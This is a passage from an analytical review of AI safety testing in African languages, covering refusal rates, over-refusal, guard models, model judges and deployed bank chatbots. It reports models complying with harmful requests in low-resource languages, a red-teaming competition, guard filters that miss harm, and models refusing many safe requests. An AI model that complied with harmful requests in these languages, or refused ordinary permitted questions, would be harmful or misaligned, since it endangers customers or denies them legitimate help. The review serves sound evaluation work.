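All these rates are probably higher than they would be for an ordinary sample of harmful requests, because when the researchers assembled the 343 locally written requests, they dropped those that GPT-5.2 easily refused.

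### Why some studies find a much larger drop

Yong and colleagues reported in 2023 that GPT-4 answered unsafe requests in low-resource languages that it refused in English. Faruna built on that work with the LSR test, in which refusals fell from about 90% in English to about 55% in Yoruba, 50% in Igbo, 40% in Hausa and 35% in Igala. Dahir's *SomaliBench Eval* (2026) found an even larger drop in Somali.

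| Study | Models | Refusals in English | Refusals in African languages | Replies that count as refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Akinode and colleagues | 16, mostly large | 78.1% | 62.7% | Explicit refusals, according to a model judge |
| Faruna | Gemini 2.5 Flash | about 90% | 35–55% | Replies with stock English phrases, or under 20 words |
| Dahir | Four open models of 7 to 9 billion parameters | 83–100% | 5–60% | Refusals and safe redirections, according to a model judge |

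Dahir chose models that run on an ordinary Apple computer. Llama 3.1 8B refused all 100 harmful requests in English but only 7 in Somali, while Gemma 2 9B refused all 100 in English and 60 in Somali. Faruna tested one commercial model in January 2026. Results in *TukaBench* vary too much between models for one to represent the others.

Igala has about two million speakers but is almost absent from language datasets, and Somali also has few resources. Akinode and colleagues chose better-resourced African languages because they needed reliable annotators. Their average would probably be worse if they had included Igala. The choice of languages explains less of the difference between the two studies in Hausa, Igbo and Yoruba, which both cover.

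Faruna's English requests are blunt. The African-language requests have the same harmful aims, but Faruna wrote them directly in each language and gave many of them a historical, fictional or cultural setting. Some of the drop in refusals from English to Hausa may therefore come from the indirect wording. Fourteen requests per language are also too few to estimate refusal rates precisely. Five refusals out of 14 is about 36%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 16% to 61%. The difference between Yoruba and Igbo is about one request.

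Faruna's scoring software looked for English phrases such as "cannot assist", so it could count a polite refusal in Yoruba as compliance. It could also count deflections as compliance, because the test had only two categories, refusal and compliance. In *TukaBench*, Gemini 3.1 Pro, a relative of the model Faruna tested, refused 53.6% of the harmful requests in African languages, which is within Faruna's range, but complied with only 2.4%. With two categories, the other 44% would have looked like compliance too. Faruna does document four clearly harmful answers, one in each language, so the model did comply with some harmful requests, but how often is uncertain.

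Most of the drop comes from replies that Dahir classed as unclear. Aya 23 8B gave unclear replies to 91 of the 100 harmful requests in Somali, Llama to 81, Qwen2.5 7B to 71 and Gemma to 30. Only 30 of the 400 replies from the four models counted as harmful compliance. Nine of these were coherent passages of mostly Somali text, all from Gemma, which also wrote the best Somali. Gemma was therefore the most useful model for both ordinary customers and fraudsters, although it refused more often than the others.

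*Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) reports a smaller gap between English and other languages. Government AI institutes jointly tested two open models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2 27B, in ten languages including Swahili and Malay. Safety in every language stayed within about 10–15% of the English result. People who read each language judged the answers, and safety was the share they found acceptable, so a harmless answer could pass without being a refusal. Most of the ten languages also have far more text available than Hausa or Somali.

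*TukaBench* is the better guide to how much explicit refusals drop for large commercial models in the bigger African languages. Dahir's results are closer to what a provider should expect from a small open model.

### A perfect refusal rate in Hausa

Refusal rates can also be far too high. In *Aligning Large Language Models for Safety in African Languages*, Lemofouet, Uzor and colleagues (2026) tested Qwen2.5 7B in Hausa on 500 harmful requests and recorded a 100% refusal rate before any extra training.

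The same model refused 25 of Dahir's 100 harmful requests in Somali. The Hausa study tested a different language, but most of the contrast probably comes from its scoring. A Gemini model labeled each answer only as safe or unsafe, and safe answers counted as refusals. When asked how to steal candles from a shop, the tested model gave a muddled description of the shop, which counted as a refusal because it was harmless.

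A second measure exposed the problem. The judge also rated the language of each answer as high, medium or low quality, and the researchers combined the ratings:

quality = (number of high answers + 0.5 × number of medium answers) / all answers

Of the answers to harmful requests, 0.4% were high quality, 3.4% were medium and 96.2% were low. Counting each medium answer as half gives a score of 0.004 + 0.5 × 0.034 = 0.021. A bank that saw only the refusal rate would think the chatbot was perfectly safe and miss that it could hardly write Hausa.

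The researchers then tried to improve the model with safety tuning. They machine-translated English examples from an existing safety dataset. People corrected 3,000 of the translations, and another 7,000 stayed uncorrected. The model learned to imitate good answers in the first stage and learned from pairs of better and worse answers in the second. The refusal rate was 100% for every version, so the table omits it. Helpfulness is a score from 0 to 1 on 200 harmless requests that Hausa speakers wrote.

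| Version | Safe requests refused | Helpfulness | Language quality on harmful requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 9.6% | 0.256 | 0.021 |
| First stage, 3,000 examples | 40.5% | 0.180 | 0.238 |
| First stage, 10,000 examples | 24.5% | 0.260 | 0.350 |
| Both stages, 3,000 examples | 11.0% | 0.255 | 0.023 |
| Both stages, 10,000 examples | 11.0% | 0.235 | 0.036 |

After the first stage, the model could refuse in readable Hausa, but it also refused many more safe requests. With the 3,000 corrected examples, it refused four in ten safe requests. For example, it declined to name the Emir of Kano. The uncorrected translations helped on every measure, probably because the model needed more Hausa text of any kind.

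The second stage brought over-refusal back down, and the researchers conclude that it taught the model when to refuse. It may instead have erased what the first stage taught, which fits the table at least as well. After the second stage, every score is close to the original model's, and some of the sample answers match the original's almost word for word.

No version was good enough for customers. The most helpful one scored only 0.26, and that overstates its helpfulness. When it was asked about *dahu*, a Hausa dish made from millet, it replied fluently that dahu was an organisation that looks after animals, and the judge rated the answer helpful and its language high quality. A bank that used the same kind of judge could give a good grade to a fluent answer with an invented fee.

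Training on *AfriGuard*'s own material worked better. It raised the African-language safety score of AfriqueQwen3.5 4B from 50.5 to 73.9 and its language quality score from 39.4 to 55.0, but its cultural understanding score fell from 58.2 to 47.8. The same process produced both the training and test requests, so the model may have improved less on requests from real customers. Training the model to state a safety label and a risk category before each answer lowered its safety score to 38.5.

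### Refusing safe requests

A test that uses only harmful requests would not show whether a model also refuses safe ones. *PowerBench* (2026) notes that in two earlier tests, the models that refused more of the harmful requests also tended to refuse more of the safe ones. A provider that picks the model with the highest refusal rate on such a test may therefore pick the one that helps customers least.

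Akinode and colleagues measured over-refusal with 100 safe requests that closely resemble harmful ones. For instance, the harmful request is for a guide to cheating in online exams, and its safe counterpart is for a guide to getting an edge in them. Averaging their results for eight models gives these figures:

| Reply to a safe request | English | Six African languages |
|---|---|---|
| Answered | 39.6% | 32.5% |
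| Refused | 47.8% | 39.6% |
| Deflected | 12.6% | 27.9% |

Models refused safe requests less often in the African languages than in English, but customers would not benefit, because deflections more than doubled. Claude Haiku 4.5 refused 41% of the safe requests in English and about 24% in the African languages, while its deflections rose from 12% to 39%. GPT-5.2 refused harmful requests more reliably than most models, but it also refused the most safe ones, at 72% in English and 59% in the African languages.

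These refusal rates look too high to be accurate, since people would hardly use a model that refused 72% of reasonable questions, even suspicious-sounding ones. The judge may have been too quick to label answers as refusals, and the native speakers checked only answers to harmful requests. The differences between languages are probably more reliable than the rates themselves, although the judge may also make more mistakes in the African languages.

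On ordinary requests, over-refusal is usually much rarer. Dahir, a native speaker, labelled answers to 50 harmless requests in Somali. Llama 3.1 8B refused none of them, Gemma 2 9B 4%, Qwen2.5 7B 12% and Aya 23 8B 34%. But Llama's answers were helpful only 2% of the time, Qwen's never, and Gemma's only 32%. If a model can't write the language, neither a low over-refusal rate nor a high refusal rate for harmful requests is reassuring.

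The over-refusal rate for bank customers' questions about fraud or theft would probably fall between these two sets of results, but none of the studies tested such questions in an African language.

### Translated requests and local ones

Most of these tests started from English, and people in Kano or Accra might phrase a harmful request differently. *The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages* used both literal and locally adapted requests. It also calculated how likely four open models of 7 to 8 billion parameters were to respond to them with a standard refusal phrase, such as "I'm sorry" or its Swahili equivalent, "Samahani".

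Local phrasing made almost no difference to the average probability, which was 1.05% for the literal versions and 1.15% for the local ones. Hausa had the highest figures, 3.57% and 3.95%, while Amharic, Swahili and Twi were all below 0.25%.

These probabilities are better suited to comparing two wordings than to estimating how often a model refuses, because a model can refuse in words that are not on the list or in another language. The paper goes too far in treating them as evidence that the models fail to begin a refusal in more than 98.8% of cases. Aziz and colleagues counted far more refusals than that would imply from open models of similar size.

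Native speakers who read the answers found that the models distorted or misread both kinds of request, but in several cases followed the literal version more faithfully. The speakers also found that a Mistral model complied with a harmful request in coherent, grammatical Swahili, so poor language skills do not explain every failure.

In *TukaBench*, models complied with harmful requests more often when the requests were adapted to African settings than when the originals were only translated. Akinode and colleagues conclude that tests based only on translation underestimate the risk. Their figures support this, but also show that much of the effect is unrelated to language. The table gives harmful compliance on the original 100 requests, then on the adapted ones.

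| Model | English | Average of seven African languages |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 3% → 23% | 15% → 28% |
| GPT-5.2 | 1% → 7% | 3% → 11% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 2% → 17% | 32% → 38% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 2% → 11% | 4% → 8% |
| DeepSeek 3.2 | 0% → 12% | 19% → 20% |

For four of the five models, compliance rose more in English than in the African languages. The adapted requests name local places and institutions and differ in content from the originals. Models may have less information about these harms, or the new details may make a request sound more like an ordinary question. A bank in Lagos should therefore use Nigerian examples to test its English chatbot as well as its Hausa and Yoruba ones.

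### Fraud and financial harm

Published results reveal little about how models handle the requests that would most worry a payment company. *AfriGuard* groups fraud, scams and tax evasion with drug trafficking and smuggling, and its safety scores are averages across all ten categories. *TukaBench* has categories for fraud and economic harm, but the results above also combine them with others. Faruna's test contains no financial fraud. The Hausa study kept economic crime and cybercrime but dropped white-collar crime and privacy violations as irrelevant to the local context, which is questionable because people in the region use mobile money.

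In Dahir's averages by category, the drop in refusals from English to Somali was largest for privacy requests, which include identity theft and stolen passwords, at 80 percentage points. There were only ten such requests, and most of the study's overall drop came from unclear answers.

Vij and colleagues describe a test with 100 prompts on non-violent crime, a category that includes money laundering and tax evasion. They found that in some languages, including Swahili and Malay, the models sometimes began with a warning and then gave partial instructions for the harmful act. A check of only the first sentence would misclassify such an answer as a refusal.

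A competition produced a much larger set of tests. In March 2026, GSMA (2026) and Zindi, a platform for data-science competitions, launched a challenge to find safety failures in African languages. In the announcement, they listed financial services among the sectors where such failures carry growing risks. Participants submitted 42,329 attempts, and in July GSMA and Zindi published the resulting benchmark of 4,216 tests. According to GSMA's *African Trust & Safety LLM Benchmark*, a third of the tests are in Swahili and about a fifth in Hausa.

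GSMA says the benchmark covers financial risk, but this is not one of the eight largest categories of harm. The smallest of those eight accounts for 6.1% of the tests, so a separate category for financial risk could contain at most about 257 tests. Some fraud may also fall under "illegal activity", which makes up 13%.

Zindi kept 4,216 of 42,329 attempts, removing duplicates and any that did not reliably produce a harmful answer, as meganomaly (2026) explains in *Final Scores Are Live*, a post for the platform. Broken or incoherent answers did not qualify. The collection therefore shows that particular failures exist, but not how common they are, and the 10% of attempts that were kept is not a failure rate for the models. tech.africa's *African crowd builds 4,216 AI safety tests in 8 languages* notes that the published material gives no results for individual models.

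The participants also worked with small open models rather than the commercial ones a bank might buy. Zindi's *The African Trust & Safety LLM Challenge* (2026) lists a Swahili model with two billion parameters and a Zulu model with 0.4 billion. GPT-5.6 Luna may easily refuse a harmful request that a model of that size would answer.

Kenya's AI safety institute has tested how models handle fraud in Swahili more directly. *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026) describes the institute's part in another joint government exercise, in which models acted as agents that could use tools. The tasks involved either fraud or leaks of sensitive information, and the testers checked whether the model refused and whether it used its tools correctly. This setup is closer to a chatbot that can move money than any of the question-and-answer tests are.

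But *Language-Specific Gaps in AI Safety Training Datasets* (2026) warns against taking this work as evidence that models have been checked for safety in Swahili. The tasks do not cover requests for harmful content, such as a fake bank message. They are also becoming dated. The exercise took place in July 2025, and *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (November 2026) found no later exercise by the same network of institutes.

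## Whether safety filters and automatic graders can read the language

A provider's staff cannot read every conversation, so software does much of the checking. Guard models screen messages while customers use the chatbot, and model judges grade its answers during testing. Both can misread Hausa or Wolof for the same reasons the chatbot does.

### Guard models on African-language requests

*AfriGuard* also tested how well guard models could classify the benchmark's requests as safe or unsafe. The models included widely used ones such as Llama Guard, ShieldGemma and WildGuard. In the African languages, nearly half of them had an F1 score of 53.1% or less. Half of the requests are safe and half are harmful, so random guessing would score about 50%. Larger models did not always do better. ShieldGemma, for example, scored 53.1% with 9 billion parameters and less with 27 billion.

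General-purpose models, which weren't built as filters, mostly did better at the same task. The best open model, the African-adapted AfriqueQwen3.5 9B, scored 90.6%. Commercial models also did well, but DeepSeek-V4-Flash scored about 15 points lower in African languages than in English. The requests were clear-cut, so all these models would probably do worse on the ambiguous messages that customers send.

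The guard models also made different kinds of mistakes. Llama Guard and WildGuard tended to miss harmful requests, while the others more often flagged safe ones. Suppose a customer in Kano gets a suspicious call and asks the bank's chatbot in Hausa how fraudsters obtain PINs. A guard model that flags too much blocks the question, and the customer gets a standard refusal. A guard model that misses harm lets the question through, but also a fraudster's request for a fake bank message. The only remaining protection is then the chatbot's own refusal, which is often weaker in Hausa too. The bank is more likely to hear about blocked questions than missed harmful requests, because fraudsters have no reason to report a filter's failure.

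A filter with a good F1 score can still block many harmless customer messages. Suppose a filter catches 90% of harmful messages and wrongly flags 10% of safe ones. On a test with equal numbers of each, its F1 is 90%. If a bank receives 10,000 messages, of which 50 are harmful, the filter catches 45 of those and blocks 995 harmless ones.

A bank might also want the filter to name the type of harm, so it can send suspected fraud to a specialist team. Guard models are even worse at this. When they chose among ten categories of harm in African languages, none averaged more than 33% F1, and many scored below 10%. The best commercial models averaged 54%.

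### Checking answers against a provider's own rules

A chatbot can break a bank's rules, for example by promising a refund, without writing anything an ordinary guard model would flag as unsafe. Some newer guard models can check a conversation against a written policy. *UbuntuGuard* (Abdullahi, Mgonzo and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on this task in ten African languages.

Bankers, doctors, lawyers and other professionals in six African countries had written questions to provoke bad answers, and GPT-5 turned each question into a policy of five to eight rules. Two other models wrote conversations in which a chatbot either followed the rules or broke at least one. Google Translate then translated the policies and conversations. The table shows F1 scores for some of the models tested.

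| Model | Everything in English | English policy, African-language conversation | Everything in the African language |
|---|---|---|---|
| NeMoGuard 8B (guard) | 36.9 | 1.8 | 1.4 |
| Llama Guard 3 8B (guard) | 50.2 | 44.5 | 37.6 |
| PolyGuard 7B (guard) | 58.3 | 60.5 | 60.9 |
| DynaGuard 8B (guard) | 82.1 | 67.8 | 75.4 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard 20B (guard) | 97.3 | 84.9 | 78.3 |
| gpt-oss 20B (general) | 98.5 | 81.4 | 75.4 |
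| Llama 3.3 70B (general) | 98.5 | 87.6 | 76.5 |
| DeepSeek 3.1 671B (general) | 98.4 | 83.1 | 80.6 |

The first three models apply fixed safety categories and can't adapt to a new policy, which helps explain why they did badly even in English. NeMoGuard caught almost no violations in the African languages. The other five models could use the policy. DynaGuard scored 82.1 in English and lost between 7 and 14 points when the conversation was in an African language. The remaining four were nearly perfect in English but lost more than 10 points in the African languages.

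Most of the strongest models did better when the policy stayed in English, and Llama 3.3 scored 11 points higher. A bank with rules already in English should therefore test them in English before paying for translations. Some of the difference may come from machine translation errors in the policies, so a careful human translation could narrow it.

Abdullahi and colleagues' results are more mixed than their conclusion that large general-purpose models consistently beat specialised guard models. The 20-billion-parameter gpt-oss-safeguard scored about 3 points higher than the general model it was built from in both African-language tests. The 120-billion-parameter version scored about 13 points lower than its general counterpart when everything was in the African language.

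Accuracy also varied by language. The researchers broke down errors by language for some of the models. With everything translated, those models misclassified 24% of the conversations in Swahili, 42% in Luganda and 44% in Nyanja, the main language of Malawi, compared with about 50% for guessing.

### Small filters trained on African data

A small safety filter may be a fairly cheap remedy for these failures. For *AfriGuard*, researchers trained AfroXLMR, an older multilingual model with 270 million parameters, to label requests as safe or unsafe, using the benchmark's training portion and a larger set of English requests about 40 African countries. They report that the filter is competitive with models up to 30 times its size. A bank could run a filter this small on its own machines instead of sending customers' messages to an outside company.

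But the paper directly compares the filter with ShieldGemma 9B, whose 53.1% is a low score to beat. The filter also had an advantage because the same process produced its training and test requests, although the test used new situations. It may have learned which phrases Grok 3 tends to use in harmful requests. One prompt in the study, based on the guidelines for human annotators, lists "step-by-step" and "how to avoid detection" as possible signs of harmful intent. A worried customer asking how fraudsters avoid detection would use the same words. A bank that trained such a filter would need to add many genuine questions about fraud, labelled as safe.

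The researchers also trained a small model to detect refusals, which would let a provider count them without paying for a large model to judge replies. The small model scored above 90% F1 in both English and the African languages, while an existing multilingual detector scored below 70%. The existing detector was not trained specifically for African languages and could process only 512 tokens, so it may have cut off long replies.

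The 90% score may overstate how well the detector recognizes refusals. Its input includes both the request and the reply, but in the data used to train and test it, every harmful request came with a refusal and every safe request with a helpful answer. The detector could therefore score well from the request alone. The test doesn't show whether it can identify a refusal of a safe question, which is the mistake a bank would most want to count. The detector also has only two labels, so it must classify a deflection as either a refusal or an answer.

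### How often model judges agree with native speakers

Some model judges often give no usable judgement on harmful material. *AfriGuard* tested three judges and found that Claude Fable 5 gave no usable judgement for 63% of the harmful requests in English and 71% of those in African languages. For Gemini 3.8 Flash, the figures were 5% and 36%. GPT-5.6 Sol almost always gave a judgement, which is one reason *AfriGuard* uses it. A tester who drops ungraded answers loses many of the cases that matter most, and may lose more of them in Hausa than in English.

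When model judges do give a grade, they often disagree with people who speak the language. Akinode and colleagues compared the grades from three model judges with the majority label from three native speakers on 250 answers per language. The table shows the percentage of answers on which the judges agreed with the majority label.

| Language | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 3.5 | Claude Opus 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
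| Swahili | 79.8 | 75.3 | 72.0 |
| Hausa | 69.5 | 75.7 | 73.6 |
| Chichewa (Nyanja) | 66.1 | 71.2 | 67.6 |
| Yoruba | 60.6 | 67.3 | 69.0 |
| Igbo | 57.8 | 64.7 | 67.1 |
| Amharic | 57.0 | 62.6 | 60.1 |
| All six | 65.1 | 69.5 | 68.2 |

The two newer judges agreed with the speakers slightly more often overall, with the largest gains in Igbo and Yoruba, but both did worse than GPT-4.1 in Swahili. A provider therefore can't assume that a newer judge will grade better in every language.

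A program that labelled every Amharic answer a deflection without reading it would have agreed with the speakers at least as often as GPT-4.1 did. The researchers left out 36 of the 250 answers because each speaker had chosen a different label, and at least 122 of the remaining 214 (57%) were deflections. In Swahili, always choosing the most common label would have matched at most 64% of the speakers' labels, so GPT-4.1's 79.8% reflects some real ability.

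Some of the disagreement comes from answers that native speakers also find hard to classify, especially when the chatbot has written muddled Amharic.

### Approving a score and choosing one

Orange's results look far better. Lecorvé and colleagues showed three Wolof speakers the scores Gemini models gave to 450 answers and asked whether they agreed. The speakers accepted 95% of the scores from Gemini 2.5 Flash and 99% of those from Gemini 2.5 Pro. Wolof has much less text than Amharic or Yoruba, so one would expect an automatic grader to do worse in it.

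Much of the difference probably comes from the method. Orange's speakers saw a score and decided whether it was acceptable. Someone who would have given an answer 3 out of 5 may well accept a 4, and approving a score takes less effort than explaining why it is wrong. The speakers in Akinode and colleagues' study chose a label without seeing the judge's, and only an exact match counted as agreement.

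Orange's own data show how big this effect could be. The two Wolof speakers who rated Google Translate's 50 sentences for meaning gave the same rating only 64% of the time, although they were within one point of each other 88% of the time. So even if speakers accept 99% of a model's scores, they are unlikely to have chosen the same scores on their own.

The human check in *AfriGuard* also asked reviewers to approve or reject the judge's labels, and it also produced high figures. Three of its languages overlap with those that Akinode and colleagues tested:

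| Language | Reviewers approved the judge's label | Judge matched independent labels |
|---|---|---|
| Swahili | 94–96% | 72–80% |
| Amharic | 92–95% | 57–63% |
| Yoruba | 87–90% | 61–69% |

The two studies used different judges and answers, so the method can't explain the whole gap. GPT-5.6 Sol may simply be a better judge than the three in the other study. Showing both groups of speakers the same answers would settle the question. Until someone does that, the approval figures are best read as an upper limit on how often a judge is right. Lecorvé and colleagues are also cautious about their judge, using its scores to compare models but not relying on them alone.

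### Consistent scores can still be wrong

A provider can't establish that a model judge is accurate just by checking that its results stay the same across repeated runs. In *Toward Cultural Alignment* (2026), a model judge marked and categorised passages in AI-generated stories in five African languages. Its categories agreed about 88% of the time on average across repeated runs, but its F1 for exact matches with the passages human annotators had marked was only 0.08 in Hausa and 0.07 in Xhosa. The task was hard, as the annotators also disagreed with one another a good deal.

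Translating the judge's instructions can also change its scores a lot. Mehrabi, Aliannejadi and Siro (2026), in *Prompting Strategy Effects Depend on the Judge*, had four open models rate text in 27 languages, most of them African, on a scale of 1 to 5. Most of the text was correct and written by people, so a good judge should have scored it highly in every language. When the instructions were in the language of the text instead of English, Gemma 3's average score rose by 0.83 points and Aya Expanse's fell by 0.32. The largest drop in any one language was 2.16 points, in Yoruba. A bank that changed its judge or translated the instructions between two tests could mistake the resulting shift in scores for a change in its chatbot.

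The four judges also responded differently to the same changes in instructions. For each judge, the researchers ranked the types of instruction by the scores the judge gave, then measured how closely the judges' rankings matched, where 1 means identical and 0 means unrelated. The result was 0.46 for translations in high-resource languages and 0.04 for those in low-resource languages. Instructions that work well with one judge in English are therefore a poor guide to what will work with another in Yoruba.

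Automatic graders can be too harsh as well as too lenient. In *AFRILANGTUTOR*, native speakers of ten African languages mostly gave tutoring answers higher scores than GPT-5.2 did, with larger differences in Yoruba and Zulu. The GPT model that graded translations for *UbuntuGuard* may have been too lenient in Ewe, a language of Ghana and Togo. It gave the translated policies an average of 95% in Ewe and 43% in Igbo, which has several times as many speakers. The researchers discarded translations that scored 70% or less, so they kept all 345 Ewe test cases but only 98 of the 388 in Igbo. No Ewe speaker checked the translations. They may really have been better than the Igbo ones, but the model may also have missed mistakes because it was weak in Ewe.

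Bashkir, a Turkic language of Russia, is a clearer case of automatic judges missing poor language. In *Parameter-Efficient Adaptation of Large Language Models to a Low-Resource Agglutinative Language* (2026), the judges' scores for grammar correlated with native speakers' scores at 0.46. For whether the text was proper Bashkir, the correlation was only 0.16 and not statistically significant. On the second measure, the judges ranked GPT-2, a small model from 2019, above a much newer Russian model, while the speakers ranked them the other way round. A bank that used such scores to choose a chatbot could pick the one its customers understand least.

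Researchers often rely on such scores anyway. *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) reviews 33 papers that used model judges in several languages or in low-resource ones. It finds that researchers tended to trust the judges too much and commonly used only one per paper.

### Why counting shared words does not help

Word-overlap metrics such as BLEU and METEOR avoid some of these problems because they involve no judge. They are also cheap and give the same result every time.

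Shared words are a poor measure of meaning. Suppose the reference answer is "Pesa haijafika", Swahili for "The money has not arrived". The answer "Fedha hazijafika" means the same but shares no whole word with it. "Pesa imefika" means "The money has arrived" but shares the word "pesa", so a simple count of shared words would score it higher than the correct answer.

Lecorvé and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.12 between METEOR and native speakers' ratings of 50 Wolof translations. The speakers rated the translations highly, but METEOR gave them 0.24 out of 1. The researchers attribute the mismatch to varied spelling and to French loanwords, such as "pied" for "feet" where the reference used another Wolof term. Wolof may also allow several word orders for the same statement, while the reference contains only one.

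The correlation of 0.12 comes from 50 sentences, so the true value could plausibly lie anywhere from about −0.16 to 0.39. Most of the translations were also good, so METEOR had few bad ones to detect. It might do better on a mixture of good and terrible answers.

Model judges may still be the better of the two options. Mehrabi and colleagues tested them on translations and summaries that people had also rated. With the best type of instruction, the judges' scores had a correlation of 0.48 with the human ratings. This figure can't be compared directly with Orange's because the tests included English material. It is also too low for a provider to rely on a model judge alone when deciding whether a chatbot is ready for customers.

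## What banks and mobile-money operators have deployed, and what is known of its performance

Several African operators and banks offer chatbots, some of which work in African languages. Most published figures cover usage or response speed, and very few cover whether the answers are correct. The table summarises what companies and news reports have disclosed about six systems, including one in Malaysia for which more detail is public than for the African ones.

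| Chatbot | Languages named | What it does | Published figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zuri, Safaricom (Kenya) | Not stated | Answers questions, sells airtime and data, starts M-PESA reversals | No accuracy figure given |
| Yamurai, Econet (Zimbabwe) | Shona, Ndebele | Answers questions | Understands and answers 80% of queries in Shona |
| TOBi, Vodacom (South Africa) | English, isiZulu | Answers questions | "Understanding rate" of 95% by voice and 93% by text |
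| Absa's chatbot (South Africa) | Not stated | Answers questions | 1.6 million users, over 100,000 queries a month |
| Orange's pilots (Senegal) | Wolof | Internal customer-care trials | Benchmark scores only |
| Ryt AI, Ryt Bank (Malaysia) | Malay, English, Chinese | Answers questions, makes transfers | Invented answers in under 1.5% of cases |

Of the African chatbots in the table that already serve customers, only Econet's has a published figure for a single language.

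### Safaricom's Zuri

Safaricom launched its chatbot Zuri in 2018 on Telegram and Facebook Messenger, and it now also runs on WhatsApp and the web. According to Safaricom's page *Zuri*, customers can use the bot to buy data, top up airtime, cancel paid text services and start an M-PESA reversal. Zuri could therefore spend customers' money and act on their accounts while it was still a scripted menu. The page doesn't list the languages Zuri understands.

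Musoba (2026) reports in *Safaricom Steps Up AI Investments as Tech Spending Hits Sh10.4 Billion* that Safaricom is adding generative AI to Zuri. The company's instructions for reversing a transaction still describe the numbered menu, so it is unclear how much of the service a language model handles.

Safaricom had 63.6 million customers in Kenya in September 2026, 18.9% more than a year earlier, and 42.3 million people used M-PESA each month. A chatbot such as Zuri is attractive at this scale because it could answer many routine questions without a matching increase in staff. Musoba's article gives no accuracy figure for Zuri in any language.

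Safaricom is also adding AI to the payment process. In April 2026 it merged its two customer apps into My OneApp, which handles balance queries and bill payments, according to The Standard's *Inside Safaricom's multi-billion shilling bet on AI*. It plans to add features that would use customers' spending to predict their routine payments, according to Capital FM Kenya's *Safaricom to Introduce AI Features in My OneApp for Automated Payments* (2026). Another feature, AI Pay, reads a printed or handwritten receipt and fills in the number of the business to pay, according to Ngugi's *Safaricom AI Pay Lets M-PESA Users Scan Receipts to Pay* (2026).

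AI Pay depends little on the customer's language, but one misread digit could send a payment to the wrong business. Safaricom's older apps and phone menus have a check, Hakikisha, that could catch such an error. It shows the name of the business, the amount and the fee before the customer confirms.

### Shona and Ndebele in Zimbabwe

Econet, a Zimbabwean telecom operator, has done more than most to build a chatbot for local languages. In November 2026 it released Shona 2.0, the latest model behind its customer-support chatbot, Yamurai. Econet says the model can understand and answer 80% of customer queries, a rate it considers comparable to that for international languages (DailyNews, *Econet Ai boosts Yamurai capabilities, launches Shona 2.0 model*, 2026). It also says the model can handle queries that mix Shona and English.

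Econet doesn't explain how it arrived at 80%. It could be the share of messages the model matched to a known purpose, the share of conversations that never reached a human agent, or the share of answers that a Shona speaker judged correct. If the chatbot replied to 80% of queries and one reply in four was wrong, only 60% of queries would have received a correct answer.

Econet also says that no African language model had reached this level before. That claim is hard to assess without a common test, and it is probably untrue for simple tasks, since Orange's adapted model scored 0.89 at sorting spoken Wolof requests into ten purposes.

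The 80% figure may not apply equally to all Shona speakers either. Econet has only begun to train the model on six dialects, so speakers whose dialects differ most from the existing training data probably get worse results.

No performance figure is given for the Ndebele version of Econet's chatbot. DailyNews' *Econet Ai unveils Ndebele chatbot launch* (2026) reported in early September that the chatbot would launch later that month. By November, Econet was giving October as the launch date and promising a second version before the end of the month. With releases this frequent, a test result could be out of date within weeks, so Econet would need to test every release.

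The November announcement describes Yamurai as answering queries and doesn't mention mobile money. Econet says it is developing "agentic" chatbots, meaning ones that can take actions as well as answer queries, but gives no example of an action Yamurai can perform.

### English and isiZulu in South Africa

Vodacom's TOBi answers South African customers by voice and text in English and isiZulu, the home language of almost a quarter of the population. An undated article by Lifestyle and Tech reports an "understanding rate" of 95% for voice and 93% for text. The article doesn't define the term or give separate figures for English and isiZulu, and it says TOBi converses mostly in English.

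A high overall rate can therefore hide a low one in isiZulu. Suppose nine out of ten text conversations are in English, and TOBi understands 97% of those. For the overall rate to be 93%, it would have to understand only 57% of the isiZulu conversations:

isiZulu rate = (93 − 0.9 × 97) / 0.1 = 57

These inputs are invented, and the real isiZulu rate may be much better, but the published figure doesn't show whether the isiZulu service is good or poor. A chatbot that interprets a request correctly may also still give a wrong answer.

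Absa, one of South Africa's four biggest banks, has published only usage figures for its chatbot. It handles more than 100,000 queries a month from about 1.6 million users, according to ITWeb's *Absa's AI chatbot reaches 1.6m users* (2026). That is about one query per user every 16 months, so the 1.6 million probably includes everyone who has ever used the chatbot or could use it, not just monthly users.

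Absa calls its chatbot agentic, but describes it only as asking clarifying questions and giving personalised answers. The bank operates in 12 African countries. ITWeb doesn't report which of them have the chatbot or which languages it understands.

### Pilots and ready-made products

Orange's Wolof models are at an earlier stage. Lecorvé and colleagues say the intended uses include answering common questions, helping with transactions and analysing past conversations. Their results come from benchmarks and employees' comparisons of answers, not from the pilots, so they don't show how many customers' problems the models solved.

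Companies can buy a ready-made model instead of building their own. *AI gets chatty in Swahili* (Russo, 2026) reports that Pawa AI, which has an office in Nairobi, sells voice assistants that speak Swahili, Kikuyu, Luo, Meru and Kamba. Pawa AI also offers a chat window for business websites in more than 35 languages, including Hausa and Yoruba. The business picks a template, uploads its documents and pastes a short piece of code into its site.

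Russo's article includes no accuracy figures and no names of banks that use these products. A small lender could use such a product to offer support in Hausa without employing anyone who can read the answers. A long list of supported languages means only that the software will accept and produce text in them.

### How Ryt Bank moves money

Ryt Bank, a licensed digital bank in Malaysia, lets customers make payments by typing an instruction such as "Transfer RM10 to Mike" to its assistant, Ryt AI. Chua and colleagues say that a conventional transfer takes five to eight screens and 30 to 45 seconds. In 2025 Ryt AI had more than 50,000 users and processed about 80,000 transactions a month. Some of the researchers work for the bank or the laboratory that built its model, so this is the developers' own account.

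The system uses four specialised agents, all built on the same in-house language model, ILMU. Each agent has its own instructions and its own adapter, a small set of extra parameters trained for one job. The bank's version of ILMU has fewer than 10 billion parameters. Chua and colleagues say the bank had to build its own model because financial regulation requires control over training data and updates.

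The **guardrails agent** checks each message first and blocks it if it falls into a forbidden category. When the bank learns of a new trick to evade the rules, it can block a phrase within hours and retrain the agent later. Blocking a phrase in English may not stop the same trick in Malay, so each quick fix would need a version in every language.

The agent's instructions could also lead it to block legitimate questions. They list theft and fraud as forbidden subjects with no exception for victims, so the agent might block a customer reporting a scam. They also treat attempts to alter the "tone or length" of a reply as abuse, so it might block someone asking for a shorter or simpler explanation. Chua and colleagues say their approach reduces false alarms but don't give a rate.

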